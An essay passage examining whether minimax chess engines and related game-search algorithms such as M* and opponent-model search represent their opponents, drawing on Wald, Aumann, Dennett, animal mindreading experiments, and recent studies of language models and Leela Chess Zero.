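Savage's criticism of Wald complicates the comparison with chess. He thought an individual doesn't need the worst-case rule, because a person always has some beliefs about how likely the various states are, but he saw more use for it when a group has to act together. Schelling makes a related point about mathematical discovery, where he says it would be a mistake to assume a malevolent nature because nature leaves hints. If worst-case reasoning is often too pessimistic for decisions about umbrellas and for mathematics but sensible for chess, this is presumably because a chess opponent is trying to win, and someone has to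 know this to choose the right method. Defenders of the "no" view can answer that this someone is the programmer. The finished program takes a minimum over replies in both cases, and its code doesn't include the programmer's reason for choosing that method.

A more technical difficulty comes from one of Wald's own results. Giocoli explains that, under fairly general conditions, the minimax procedure is also the best procedure for someone who assigns particular probabilities to the states of the world. A critic could therefore claim that anyone who uses minimax in effect holds those beliefs, much as some people find a hidden opponent model in equilibrium play. Wald explicitly rejected this reading. He used the probabilities as mathematical tools and did not assume that the statistician believed them.

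### Replacing the opponent

An ordinary engine would choose the same next move even if someone replaced a child opponent with a grandmaster in the middle of a game. The opponent's play affects the engine's choice only by changing the position on the board.

Defenders of the "no" view take this as evidence that the engine doesn't represent its opponent at all. A thermometer that showed 20 degrees in every room would not be measuring temperature. Similarly, if some part of a program represents the opponent, that part should change in some way when the opponent changes.

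The draughts program Chinook is an example of this indifference. Sturtevant and Bowling describe a game in which Chinook had proved that a line of play was a draw, while the humans mistakenly thought the program was winning. Chinook then made a move that led to an obvious draw, which looked like a bug, but the program was treating all draws as equal in value. A human player would have looked for the drawn line in which the opponent was most likely to make a mistake, and Chinook had no way to do this.

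The argument from replacement proves less than the argument from the guarantee, however. The engine chooses moves the same way whoever the opponent is, which shows that it has no representation of this opponent in particular. It could still represent opponents in general, as an anatomy textbook represents the human heart even though its text is the same for every patient. The case against a general representation depends on the claim that the planner needs only a guarantee.

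### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee is useful mainly when there are only two players. With three, a planner could still find a guaranteed minimum score by assuming that the other two will work together to hurt it, but Sturtevant and Bowling consider this too pessimistic. The assumption requires the other players to sacrifice their own scores and coordinate perfectly. A common alternative is to have each player in the tree choose the move that is best for that player, but the planner must then assume what each player wants.

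Sturtevant and Bowling measured how much a wrong assumption about opponents lowers a program's win rate in a three-player version of Spades with all cards face up. In Spades, players bid on how many tricks they will take and are eventually penalized for taking too many extra ones. Programs that avoided extra tricks played 600 games against programs that took as many tricks as they could. The programs avoiding extra tricks won 59.0% of the games when they correctly assumed that their opponents were trying to maximize tricks, and 44.0% when they wrongly assumed that everyone was avoiding extra tricks. In a two-player zero-sum game, by contrast, a planner with a complete search is guaranteed at least its security level even if it is wrong about the opponent's aims.

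Chess has only two players, but the floor also requires the search to reach the end of the game or the evaluation function to be exact. A chess engine instead stops at a depth limit and finds the best worst case among estimates. If no estimate were wrong by more than some amount e, the value at the current position would not be wrong by more than e either, because taking the largest or smallest of several numbers never increases the largest error. But nobody knows a useful bound on the error of a chess engine's estimates. Even when a planner correctly judges a position to be winning, the judgement helps only if the planner goes on to win.

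The engine therefore relies on an estimate of how play will continue beyond the depth limit, where half the moves are the opponent's. With perfect play, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, so its exact value is +1, 0 or −1. AlphaZero's network gives values in between. *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook chapter on learning in games, describes the network's output as the expected value of the result. An estimate of 0.4 could reflect doubt about whether the position is a win or a draw, but also how often players go wrong there. Training fits the network to the results of games, so it doesn't separate the two.

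Suppose two positions are both draws with perfect play. In self-play, every game from the first ended in a draw, while from the second the opponent's side made a losing mistake in 40% of games and drew the rest. A network that learned these averages would score the positions 0 and 0.4, and the planner would prefer the second. Chinook lacked this kind of preference, which depends on how often the opponent's side made mistakes in self-play.

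The effect is easier to see when a program learns by playing against an opponent. *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* explains that in a game of perfect information, a learner can treat the other player as part of the environment and use the same methods it would use alone. But the opponent can then train it into a poor strategy by playing badly, and exploit that strategy by switching to better moves.

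For example, take a trap that wins if the opponent misses the right reply and loses if the opponent finds it, with a safe draw as the alternative. Against an opponent who finds the reply 20% of the time, the trap is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, so the learner prefers it to the draw, which is worth 0. The minimax value of the trap is −1. Now the opponent starts finding the reply every time, and after each loss the learner moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards −1. The estimate after n losses is

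−1 + 1.6 × 0.9ⁿ,

which is about 0.05 after four losses and −0.06 after five. The learner walks into the trap five times before it switches to the draw. Its estimate had absorbed the old opponent's habit, although it had no separate description of that opponent anywhere.

### Whether an estimate is a claim about a person

Defenders of the "no" view reply that an estimate of a position is not a claim about a person. An estate agent may price houses with a formula based on floor area and distance to the station. Prices depend on what buyers want, so the formula would become inaccurate if buyers stopped caring about trains, but it doesn't represent any buyer or what a buyer believes. In the same way, an evaluation function takes in a board and returns a number without representing the opponent or the opponent's beliefs.

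Defenders can add that the evaluation function's estimate only stands in for an exact value. Near the end of a chess game, when few pieces remain, an engine can look up the exact result in a precomputed table, and minimax uses that result the same way it uses the estimate. The defenders argue that if the exact result involves no opinion about the opponent, a less accurate version of it doesn't either, and any error in the estimate is a mistake about the position.

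This reply succeeds against the claim that the engine models beliefs, because neither the estimate nor the search represents what the opponent believes. It also shows that the engine has no model of any particular opponent.

But the comparison with the exact table supports a weaker claim against the defenders, that the network's estimates contain information about how players play. Training the network on games between weaker players would change its estimates but not the table, which depends only on the rules of chess. Similarly, the estate agent's formula doesn't represent any buyer, but someone could learn from it that buyers like to live near stations. In noughts and crosses or matching pennies, a planner can calculate its security level exactly without information about how anyone plays. A chess engine with a learned evaluation function does use such information, combined into a single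 number for each position, and its guarantee depends on how accurate those numbers are.

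## The view that the assumed opponent is already a model

At an opponent's node, minimax picks a move for the opponent as well as setting a lower bound on the planner's result. In the earlier tree, where A leads to 3 or 2 and B leads to 10 or −1, B is worth −1 because the opponent would answer it with the reply worth −1. On the "yes" view, this is a prediction about another player, and the planner derives it from what that player wants and can see.

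Chess engines use the assumed opponent to predict the real opponent's moves. An engine that displays its analysis shows the expected line of play for both sides. Many engines also keep calculating while the opponent thinks, starting from the position that the expected reply would produce. If the opponent plays something else, much of that work is wasted. An engineer can check a bridge against the heaviest permitted load without expecting that load on any given day, but calculating ahead from one reply is useful mainly if the opponent is likely to play it.

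Zuckerman, Kraus and colleagues describe classical search methods as "implicitly modeling the opponent as an omniscient utility maximizer", meaning an agent that sees everything and always chooses what is best for itself. Minimax assumes that the opponent uses the planner's own evaluation function and search method, which Donkers (2003), in *Searching with Opponent Models*, thinks is unlikely ever to be true except near the end of a game. Because this assumption could be true of some opponents and false of others, it looks a lot like a description of an opponent.

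Defenders of the "yes" view can argue that every planner in a game assumes something about the other player, even if it leaves that player out of its calculation. In a simple war game, Goodman and Lucas tested a planner that improves a sequence of its own actions through random changes. Without an opponent model, it planned as if the enemy would never act, so they describe this version as having a "Do Nothing" model.

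### How the M* algorithm nests models

Carmel and Markovitch (1996), in *Incorporating Opponent Models into Adversary Search*, turned this assumption into something a user can change. They start from the premise that a minimax player has no knowledge of how its opponent makes decisions. Their algorithm, M*, which Albrecht and Stone class as recursive reasoning, takes a model of the opponent as input. This model consists of the opponent's evaluation function and the opponent's model of the planner, which has the same two parts, and so on. The models can be nested to any depth, though a search can't use more levels than the number of moves it looks ahead.

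Let f₀ be the planner's evaluation function, f₁ the one it attributes to the opponent, f₂ the one it thinks the opponent attributes to the planner, and so on up to fₙ. To choose a move, the algorithm does the following:

1. It lists the planner's legal moves.
2. For each move, it works out the opponent's reply. To do this it drops f₀ and runs the whole procedure from the opponent's side, with f₁ to fₙ.
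3. It follows that reply down the tree and values the resulting position for the planner, using the full list of functions again.
4. It chooses the move with the highest value.

At a leaf, the value is the score from the player's own function. When only fₙ is left, the algorithm has no further model to use, so it runs ordinary minimax with fₙ.

To see what the second level adds, suppose the opponent can choose X, which ends the game, or Y, after which the planner chooses between P and Q. Scores are from the planner's side, so the opponent wants a low one.

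| Outcome | Planner's score | Opponent's score | Score the opponent attributes to the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y, then P | 1 | −2 | 4 |
| Y, then Q | 6 | 5 | 3 |

The opponent thinks the planner prefers P, because 4 is more than 3. It therefore plays Y, expecting −2, which it prefers to the 0 from X. The planner then plays Q and gets 6. Without the last column, the algorithm would assume that both players see the planner's choice after Y the same way. It would then predict that the opponent expects Q, which the opponent scores at 5, and therefore plays X.

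In this example, the planner represents the opponent as having a false belief about what the planner prefers. M* therefore models beliefs in a limited sense. The beliefs concern how good positions are and how the other player judges them, while both players see the same board.

Minimax is the special case in which the evaluation functions agree at every level. Each of Carmel and Markovitch's functions scores positions from the side of the player who holds it, so agreement means that f₁ is −f₀, f₂ is f₀, f₃ is −f₀, and so on. At the last opponent node before the leaves, the reply that f₁ ranks best is therefore the one with the lowest f₀, which is the reply minimax would pick. The values passed up the tree are then the same as in minimax, and so are the replies based on them, all the way to the current position.

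Those who think such planners do reason about other agents can argue that a minimax planner already has an opponent model, because it assumes that the opponent shares all the planner's beliefs about the game but wants the planner to lose.

### The same tree with a mistaken opponent

M* with a single level of modelling is known as opponent-model search. According to Donkers, two groups invented it independently in 1993: Carmel and Markovitch in Haifa, and Iida, Uiterwijk, van den Herik and Herschberg in Maastricht. The planner keeps two values for each position. One is u(s), the minimax value according to the opponent's evaluation function, and the other is v(s), what the position is worth to the planner. With both counted from the planner's side, the rules for v are:

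- If s is a leaf, v(s) is the planner's own score.
- If it is the planner's turn, v(s) is the largest v among the positions it can move to.
- If it is the opponent's turn, v(s) is the v of the position with the smallest u.

Only the last rule differs from minimax, which would take the smallest v.

Suppose the opponent wrongly scores the outcome worth 10 as −4 for the planner, and agrees with the planner about the other three.

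| Planner's move | Planner's scores for the replies | Opponent's scores | Predicted reply | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 or 2 | 3 or 2 | The one worth 2 | 2 |
| B | 10 or −1 | −4 or −1 | The one worth 10 | 10 |

The opponent plays the reply worth 10 because it thinks that reply is winning. B's value rises from −1 to 10, and the planner now prefers B to A. If two replies look equally good to the opponent, the planner's safest choice is to assume the opponent will play the one the planner likes less.

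Donkers shows with a small game that knowing the opponent can turn a lost position into a won one. Five matches lie on a table, two players take turns removing one, two or three of them, and whoever takes the last match wins. The first player can force a win by taking one. After that move, minimax scores all three of the second player's replies as equal losses. But if the second player knows that the first player never takes three, the second player should take one match, leaving three. The first player then has to leave one or two, and the second player takes what remains and wins.

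### What a wrong model costs

Iida and his colleagues defined two numbers to compare using an opponent model with using minimax. The possible gain is how much more the planner gets than with minimax if its model is right. The risk is how much less it gets than with minimax if the opponent judges positions as the planner does. Choosing B has a possible gain of 10 − 2 = 8 and a risk of 2 − (−1) = 3.

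If the planner isn't certain of its model, it can use a probability. Let q be the chance that the opponent makes the mistake. B is worth

10q − (1 − q) = 11q − 1

on average, while A is still worth 2. B is therefore better when q is more than 3/11, which is also the risk divided by the sum of the risk and the gain. In Monte Carlo tree search, the same threshold applied to the share of visits that went to the mistaken reply. Here q is an estimate of how a particular player behaves, and evidence about that player can change it.

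Reibman and Ballard had already proposed a way to set such probabilities in 1983, as Donkers recounts. Their planner ranks the opponent's replies from best to worst and gives the reply with rank r a weight of

(1 − p)^(r−1) × p,

then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number p measures how reliable the opponent is. With p at 1, the opponent always finds the best reply, as in minimax. As p approaches 0, the opponent gets closer to playing at random. With two replies, the chance of the worse one is (1 − p)/(2 − p), so the planner should prefer B when p is below 5/8.

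Donkers objects that the method ignores how difficult a position is, and that it ranks the opponent's replies using values that already include the opponent's future mistakes. The method therefore treats the opponent as someone who knows which errors it will make later and makes them anyway.

An article in ERCIM News warns that a planner may overestimate a position which the opponent assesses correctly. In the example, the planner scores one outcome at 10 and the opponent scores it at −4. Opponent-model search treats this difference as the opponent's mistake. If the opponent is right, the planner predicts the reply correctly but gets −4 from B instead of 2 from A. Minimax would have avoided B, because it assumes the opponent will avoid any outcome the planner scores highly. Donkers therefore objects to calling such disagreements "errors" by the opponent unless the planner has perfect knowledge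 of the game.

### What opponent-model search gives up, and what it gained in tests

A planner with an opponent model can't prune as much as ordinary alpha-beta. Alpha-beta stops searching B after finding the reply worth −1, but opponent-model search has to examine the other reply too, since the opponent might prefer it. It can prune only at the planner's own nodes.

Carmel and Markovitch proved that pruning in M* is impossible in general but possible when there is a limit on how much the players' evaluations can differ. Suppose the two players' scores for a position never differ by more than 2. If the opponent preferred an unexamined reply to the one worth −1, it would have to score the unexamined reply at −1 or lower. The planner would then score that reply at 1 at most, so it can drop B in favour of A. If the opponent instead scores a position at −4 when the planner scores it at 10, the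 gap is 14 and no useful limit holds. The planner therefore prunes least when the opponent's evaluations differ most from its own, which is also when a separate model matters most.

The deeper search that pruning allows can be worth more than knowledge of the opponent. In 1970, Slagle and Dixon tested a rule that gave a position a bonus for having several good moves instead of one. Donkers treats the rule as a forerunner of opponent modelling. In the board game kalah, it beat minimax by an average of 0.21 stones, while searching one move deeper than the opponent was worth 1.61 stones to minimax.

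Later experiments tested opponent-model search itself. In Carmel and Markovitch's games of draughts, a planner with a correct model of the opponent's search depth and evaluation function did better than minimax, and its advantage grew as the two players became less alike. Incorrect models could make it do worse. Gao and colleagues found an advantage of at most 4 per cent in Othello, where their planner had the opponent's exact evaluation function and searched more deeply than the opponent. Donkers notes that they did not show the difference was statistically significant.

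Donkers studied the method in random game trees, the board games Lines of Action and bao, and the chess endgame of queen against rook. He concludes in his preface that its applicability "is clearly less than expected previously". At the time, nobody had used the method in a tournament program.

These results count against opponent-model search as a way to win games, but they don't refute the "yes" view. If minimax already contains an opponent model that is roughly right for strong players, replacing it with a better one should help only a little. The losses from incorrect models also fit this view, because a bad replacement can be worse than minimax's own model.

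One detail of the draughts experiments supports the "yes" view more directly, because it shows that minimax made a definite but false assumption about what the opponent wanted. Carmel and Markovitch's evaluation function took the difference in material and subtracted 0.004 times the total number of pieces on the board, so both players slightly preferred fewer pieces on the board. But minimax gets the opponent's preferences by reversing the sign of the planner's score, so it assumed that the opponent wanted more pieces. Suppose material is equal, and the opponent can exchange pieces to leave 12 on the board or avoid the exchange and leave 14. The planner scores these outcomes at −0.048 and −0.056, so minimax predicts that the opponent will avoid the exchange. The real opponent would make the exchange because it also prefers fewer pieces.

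### Equilibrium and what players believe about each other

Some researchers find opponent models in equilibrium play as well. Li, Zanuttini and Ventos (2023), in *Opponent-model search in games with incomplete information*, write that an equilibrium rests on the implicit assumptions that both players have unlimited computing power to find it and that each knows which equilibrium the other will choose when there are several. They call these assumptions "opponent models in disguise".

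Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger worked out what players could know about each other that would lead to an equilibrium, in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995). They call a player's probabilities for the other player's moves a conjecture. In a two-player game, their conditions are that both players know:

- the payoffs of the game,
- that both players are rational, in the sense that each maximises its expected payoff given its conjecture, and
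- what both conjectures are.

If these conditions hold, the two conjectures form an equilibrium. With three or more players, their probabilities must also come from a shared starting point, called a common prior, and the conjectures must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

The uneven version of matching pennies illustrates the result. The planner wins 3 for a match on heads and 1 for a match on tails, and loses 2 for a mismatch. In equilibrium, both players show heads with probability 3/8. Suppose the planner instead believes that the opponent will show heads half the time. Heads is then worth 0.5 to the planner and tails −0.5, so a rational planner shows heads. The opponent knows the planner's conjecture and knows that the planner is rational, so it is certain of heads and shows tails. But the planner knows this about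 the opponent, so it should have been certain of tails, and its belief in equal chances contradicts the conditions. If each player instead believes that the other will show heads with probability 3/8, their conjectures satisfy the conditions, because both options are worth the same to each player and neither can work out what the other will do.

In this interpretation, the 3/8 is the probability each player assigns to the other choosing heads. The players don't have to randomize, and each might simply choose a side. This is about the strongest case for finding opponent models in equilibrium play, because the equilibrium consists entirely of the players' beliefs about each other.

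But the theorem shows only that certain beliefs are sufficient for equilibrium. Aumann and Brandenburger point out that players could also reach equilibrium by accident, without knowing much about anything. A planner that calculates 3/8 from the payoffs, as in the earlier security-level calculation, uses no conjecture about the opponent. A program that uses an equilibrium result therefore need not have reached it through those beliefs.

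In *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents*, Bowling and Veloso (2004) find the same difference between learning programs. Best-response learners try to do as well as possible against the players they meet. Equilibrium learners compute an equilibrium directly, and the strategies they learn don't depend on what the other players do, as long as the training games cover enough of the possible moves.

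When players face limits on their strategies, a game can also have a worst case for each player but no equilibrium. Matching pennies has no equilibrium if neither player can randomise, because whoever loses would want to show the other side of the coin. Yet each player still has a security level, which is −1 in the even version. The planner can therefore compute its worst case even when there are no consistent beliefs of the kind Aumann and Brandenburger describe, which makes it harder to claim that worst-case search is really equilibrium reasoning.

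### Kadane and Larkey against Harsanyi

Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey argued in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982) that a player should treat the other player's move like any other uncertain event. The player uses whatever it knows to assign probabilities to the possible moves, then chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. On this view, minimax and equilibrium are at most particular opinions about what the other player will do, and someone who knows that player may have good reason to hold a different opinion.

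John Harsanyi, a leading game theorist, replied in the same journal. He accepted that players have probabilities but objected that Kadane and Larkey ignored the most useful information available, which is that the other player is also rational and expects rational play in return. He held that players should derive their probabilities from this fact, and that working out how is the main task of game theory. Without that step, the theory's only advice to players would be to act on whatever they happened to believe.

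In the A/B tree, both sides would need a value for q, the chance that the opponent makes the mistaken reply to B. Kadane and Larkey would estimate it from the opponent's earlier games. If this opponent had made the mistake in 4 of 10 similar positions, they might set q at 0.4, which would make B worth 3.4. If the planner knew that the opponent was rational and understood the position, Harsanyi would set q at 0, and the planner would play A.

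Harsanyi's advice depends on the opponent being rational. A chess engine usually can't check this, let alone whether the opponent calculates as well as the engine does. Kadane and Larkey's approach seems plainly better for forming an opinion about how a child will play, but the two approaches give nearly the same advice against another top engine, because that engine's record gives a q close to 0.

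Both sides of this dispute assume that the planner should have probabilities for the opponent's moves. Someone who rejects that assumption can still take Wald's position that one can use the worst-case rule without believing anything about how likely the cases are.

### Whether a fixed assumption is a model

The "yes" view has to explain what belief about the opponent minimax would represent. A planner that plays A could hold any q from 0 to 3/11, so that one choice reveals little about its belief. But if the outcome worth 10 were worth 1,000 instead, B would be better for any q above 3/1,001, or about 0.3%. Minimax plays A however large the prize, and only a q of exactly 0 would justify this in every case. As a belief, minimax would therefore be certainty that the opponent won't make the mistake, even when the opponent is a child who has already made it three times that afternoon. Playing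 A requires no such certainty if the aim is to guarantee a minimum outcome.

The planner's certainty about its opponent would matter less if the planner could lose it. Donkers describes a dispute among game theorists over a similar problem. In another paper from 1995, Aumann proved that if the players' rationality is common knowledge at the start of a game of perfect information, they will play as backward induction prescribes, working from the end of the tree as minimax does. Ken Binmore and Robert Stalnaker doubted this conclusion. To decide whether a move is good, a player has to consider what would happen after it, but some positions in the tree could arise only if the other player had already acted irrationally. It seems odd to keep assuming that the other player is rational in such a position.

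Reinhard Selten had proposed an answer in 1975. He supposed that rational players sometimes make a wrong move by accident, as if a hand had trembled, and then considered what happens as the chance of this shrinks to nothing. One accident doesn't suggest another, so players can go on assuming that their opponents are rational. A minimax planner would need roughly this belief. If its opponent gives away a queen, the planner's next search still assumes that the opponent will find every defence. It is reasonable to treat one such loss as an accident, but if the opponent then gives away both rooks as well, it is hard to see the planner's assumption as a considered view of that opponent.

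Some models do respond to such evidence. Carmel and Markovitch (1994), in *The M\* Algorithm*, present a program that learns an opponent's search depth and evaluation function from examples of its play. When the program had all the features a fixed opponent used, it needed only a few examples to build a model that matched the opponent almost perfectly. Donkers developed a version of opponent-model search that treats the opponent as following a mixture of known strategies, and the planner can adapt the mixture to a real opponent.

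A model can be fixed. A crash-test dummy is a model of a human body even though it stays the same whoever drives the car. But engineers can compare the dummy with injuries in real accidents and build a better one, whereas minimax has no separate part for the opponent that a programmer could correct. To change its assumption about the opponent, a programmer would have to change the rule for the opponent's turn or add a second evaluation function, and either change would make it a different algorithm.

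Minimax is a special case of M*, but this doesn't settle the matter either, because Donkers's equations produce minimax both with and without an opponent model. One way is to give the opponent a mirrored copy of the planner's function, as above. The other is to set n to 0, which leaves only f₀ in the list and so removes the opponent model.

Li and colleagues' framework leans the other way. Their planner looks for its best worst case over a set of strategies that it considers possible for the opponent:

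max over x of [ min over y in the set of g(x, y) ],

where x and y are the two players' strategies and g is the planner's payoff. An opponent model makes the set smaller. If the set contains only one strategy, the planner plays a best response to it. If it contains every strategy, the formula gives the security level, and Li and colleagues describe this as the case without an opponent model. Here minimax is the special case in which the planner has ruled nothing out. Silence is a special case of sound in the same way, with the volume at zero.

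The "yes" view is therefore only partly right. A minimax search does more than allow for the other player's possible moves. It predicts which move that player will choose, based on an assumption about what the player wants and how well the player judges positions. The assumption can be false, as it was in the draughts experiments. But it doesn't describe any particular player, and evidence about the actual opponent can't change it, so it is not an opponent model if such a model must be able to differ from one player to another. It is one under van den Herik and colleagues' broader definition, which doesn't require this.

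A copy of M* that uses the planner's own function for the opponent is a harder case for either definition. The program has a separate description of the opponent, which a user could replace before the next game. Until someone does, this copy and ordinary minimax choose the same move in every position, provided they search to the same depth and break ties in the same way.

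## The view that behaviour, not code, settles the question

Someone watching ordinary minimax play could not tell it apart from the version of M* that uses the planner's own function for the opponent. If behaviour settles the question, then either both reason about the opponent or neither does.

### Dennett's chess computer

The best-known version of this view comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asks how someone playing against a chess computer could predict its next move. He describes three strategies, which he calls stances:

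- *The physical stance.* The player uses the laws of nature to trace the electrical signals through the machine until it prints its reply. This would work in principle, but nobody could do the calculations. It is more useful for breakdowns, since anyone can predict that an unplugged computer won't reply.
- *The design stance.* The player follows the program's instructions step by step and assumes that every part works as designed.
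- *The intentional stance.* The player assumes that the computer has certain goals and certain information, works out the most rational move given both, and expects the computer to make that move.

Someone who takes the intentional stance towards the planner in the A/B example can predict its move without seeing any code. The planner's goal is a high score, and it has the information that B allows a reply worth −1, so the rational move is A.

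Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. A player's best hope of beating one was to treat it like an intelligent human opponent. He admitted that predicting a program's moves this way is precarious, because it fails when the program has a flaw or when no single move is clearly the most rational.

He calls anything people can explain and predict this way an intentional system. He doesn't claim that such a system really has beliefs and desires. The player makes the same calculation and the same prediction whether they speak of the computer's beliefs or its stored information. The label also depends on who is predicting. An opponent, a programmer redesigning the machine and a technician repairing it can each take a different stance towards it without contradicting one another.

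A chess engine easily meets this standard, but the standard doesn't require it to have any view of its opponent's mind. Dennett notes that his prediction may depend on whether the computer has information about him, such as his inability to see four moves ahead. If he assumed an ordinary engine had this information, he would expect it to set a trap just beyond what he could foresee, even if that weakened its position. The engine would not do so, so the assumption would make his predictions worse.

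### Beliefs about beliefs

In later work, including a 1983 article on animal behaviour, Dennett sorted intentional systems into orders. A first-order system has beliefs and desires, but none about beliefs and desires. A second-order system also has beliefs or desires about beliefs and desires, its own or someone else's. One of his examples is a vervet monkey that gives the alarm call for a leopard. The monkey's desire is first-order if it wants another monkey to climb a tree, and second-order if it wants the other monkey to believe that a leopard is near.

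A first-order description of a chess engine might be that it wants to win and expects Black to recapture on g6. The second-order version adds that the engine thinks Black believes recapturing is best. With an ordinary engine, this addition never changes our prediction of what the engine will do. The engine assumes that Black judges positions as it does, so the reply it considers best for Black is always the one it expects Black to consider best. The two could differ only if the engine allowed for Black being wrong. An ordinary engine is therefore a first-order system by the behavioural standard.

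M* can do better. In the earlier example with X, Y, P and Q, the opponent wrongly thought that the planner preferred P to Q. Suppose the planner can either let the opponent choose between X and Y or take a certain 3. Minimax values the opponent's choice at 0, because it expects X, so it takes the 3. M* expects the opponent to play Y because of its mistake, values the choice at 6, and gives up the 3. Someone trying to predict M* would do well to say that it has a belief about what the opponent believes. (Strictly, this belief is third-order, since the opponent's own belief is about what the planner wants.)

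On the behavioural view, the higher-order description applies to M* when its model of the opponent differs from its own evaluation in a way that affects its moves. When the two are mirror images, the description applies to M* no more than it does to minimax, although M*'s code is the same in both cases.

### Mind-reading and rules about behaviour

An observer who sees a program give up the 3 could explain the move without mentioning beliefs. The program may have a record showing that this opponent usually plays Y in such positions. Researchers who study animal minds have argued over the same problem for decades.

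In experiments that Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello published in 2000, a subordinate chimpanzee competed with a dominant one for two pieces of food. The subordinate could see both pieces, but a barrier hid one from the dominant. Subordinates tended to go for the hidden piece, as if they knew what the dominant could see.

Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk replied that the subordinate needs only a rule about behaviour, such as leaving food alone when a dominant has faced it. Their objection applies to almost any experiment of this type. An animal can't directly observe what another sees or believes, so it has to infer this from something it can observe, such as where the other's head is pointing. But it could instead use a rule that goes straight from the direction of the head to what the other will do next, which would predict the same behaviour without the step about the mind.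 The philosopher Robert Lurz discusses this as the "logical problem" in *Mindreading Animals* (2011).

Telling the two explanations apart requires a situation in which they predict different actions. Repeating the experiment doesn't help, because both predict the same result every time. Povinelli and Vonk suggested letting chimpanzees try on two visors of different colours, one that they could see through and one that they couldn't, and then testing which of two people wearing the visors they begged from. A chimpanzee that had never watched anyone else in either visor would have no rule about how wearers behave, but it would know from its own experience which visor blocks sight.

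Lurz doubted that even this test would work, because the animal could learn that one visor blocks the line between its wearer and an object without thinking about sight. He favoured tests in which an object looks different from what it is. A rival then has a clear line of sight to the object but a false belief about it.

The same approach works for a program. Suppose the opponent has played Y in eight of ten earlier games, and then watches the planner choose Q over P in a game against someone else. A planner that counts moves still predicts Y, because its record of the opponent's moves hasn't changed, so it gives up a certain 3 and gets 0. A planner that models beliefs infers that the opponent has now learned the truth and will play X, so it takes the 3.

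A sceptic could afterwards add a rule that opponents who have seen the planner choose Q play X. The program would have to get this rule from somewhere, so the test is informative mainly the first time the program meets such a situation. If a program passes many different such tests without practice, its success is hard to explain by a separate rule for each.

### Better play without accurate beliefs

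Researchers can't look up what a chimpanzee's rival believes. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) avoided this difficulty in *Beyond Successful Play* by using opponents whose beliefs are numbers in a simulator. They tested language models in a repeated game of hide-and-seek. In each round, both players choose one of two actions at the same time. As in matching pennies, the seeker wins if the actions match and the hider wins if they differ. In live play, a game lasts 50 rounds.

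The simplest learning opponent estimates how often the language model chooses each action. More advanced opponents allow for the possibility that the language model is also learning about them. An opponent's belief is the probability it assigns to the language model's next action. Xie and colleagues could therefore separately assess the points the language model won, its forecasts of the opponent's next action, and its reports of what the opponent believed.

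These measures gave different results. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, on recorded games labelled with the best replies. As seeker against the most advanced opponent in training, it went from losing an average of 13.5 points a match to winning 2.3. Its average loss as hider fell from 14.4 points to 1.2. A version trained to answer in a longer format also improved in both roles. But that version's reports of the opponent's beliefs in six recorded games had a mean squared error of 0.016, higher than the 0.011 from always answering 50%.

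Play can improve without accurate forecasts because the seeker's best choice in this game depends only on which action the opponent is more likely to choose. If the opponent will choose the first action with probability 0.55, the seeker should choose it too. A seeker that forecasts 0.95 makes the same choice and wins the same average of 0.1 points a round as one that forecasts 0.55, although its forecast is wrong by 40 percentage points.

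A high score can also come from exploiting an opponent's simple habit. Another version of Qwen, trained by trial and error, played as seeker against an opponent that repeats an action after a win and switches after a loss. It averaged 38.3 points out of a possible 50, but −8.6 against GPT-5.4, a much stronger language model from OpenAI.

Xie and colleagues then tested GPT-5.4 itself on 54 decisions from six recorded matches. It chose the best action in 36 of them (66.7%) when it worked from its own report of the opponent's belief, and in 52 (96.3%) when it received the true belief from the simulator. In a separate set of 24 matches, its belief reports were typically off by about 16 percentage points (mean squared error 0.027), compared with about 11 for the constant guess (0.013).

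In another test, Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the opponents' exact rules, and it calculated their action probabilities almost perfectly at 52 of 54 points. It could handle the arithmetic, but it did badly at inferring beliefs from the history of play.

Even the rise to 96.3% doesn't show that GPT-5.4 reasons about beliefs once it has them. A hider avoids the action it expects from the seeker, and a seeker copies the action it expects from the hider, so a player in either role does best by choosing the action its opponent expects less. A one-line rule that reverses the supplied belief would do at least as well. Xie and colleagues accept that such a rule could use the supplied belief, and they call for tasks, like those the animal researchers were looking for, in which belief-based and simpler strategies lead to different actions.

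Asking a model to explain itself is no substitute for observing its behaviour. Xie and colleagues asked an untrained Qwen model to predict the opponent's next action and then give its own best action. When the model played the seeker, the action it gave was consistent with its prediction in only 394 of 1,000 decisions.

These results weaken the idea that winning shows an accurate understanding of the opponent's mind. They are less of a problem for the behavioural view, because forecasts and belief reports are behaviour too. A defender can say that an observer should look at everything a system does in varied situations, not only at its score.

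### Looking for future moves inside Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, but the network also plays well on its own. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked inside the network to see whether it represents future moves when it runs without search.

Jenner and colleagues used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solves but a much smaller network doesn't. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. Leela's network keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, copied the numbers for one square from the altered run into the original run, and measured how much this reduced the probability the network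 gave to the correct first move.

The square of the player's second move, such as h4 in the example, was unusually important. Changing the network's numbers for that square in one of the middle layers had an average effect large enough to lower the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, a small separate program that reads information from a network's internal numbers. It identified the player's second move with 92% accuracy, while a similar probe on a network with random settings reached 15%.

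These results concern the player's own future move. The square of the opponent's reply did not have a similar effect, and Jenner and colleagues are unsure why. One explanation they offer is that the reply was usually obvious, since they had kept only puzzles in which the smaller network gave it a probability of at least 50%. Another is that hiding the opponent's best reply from the network would not make it rate the first move lower.

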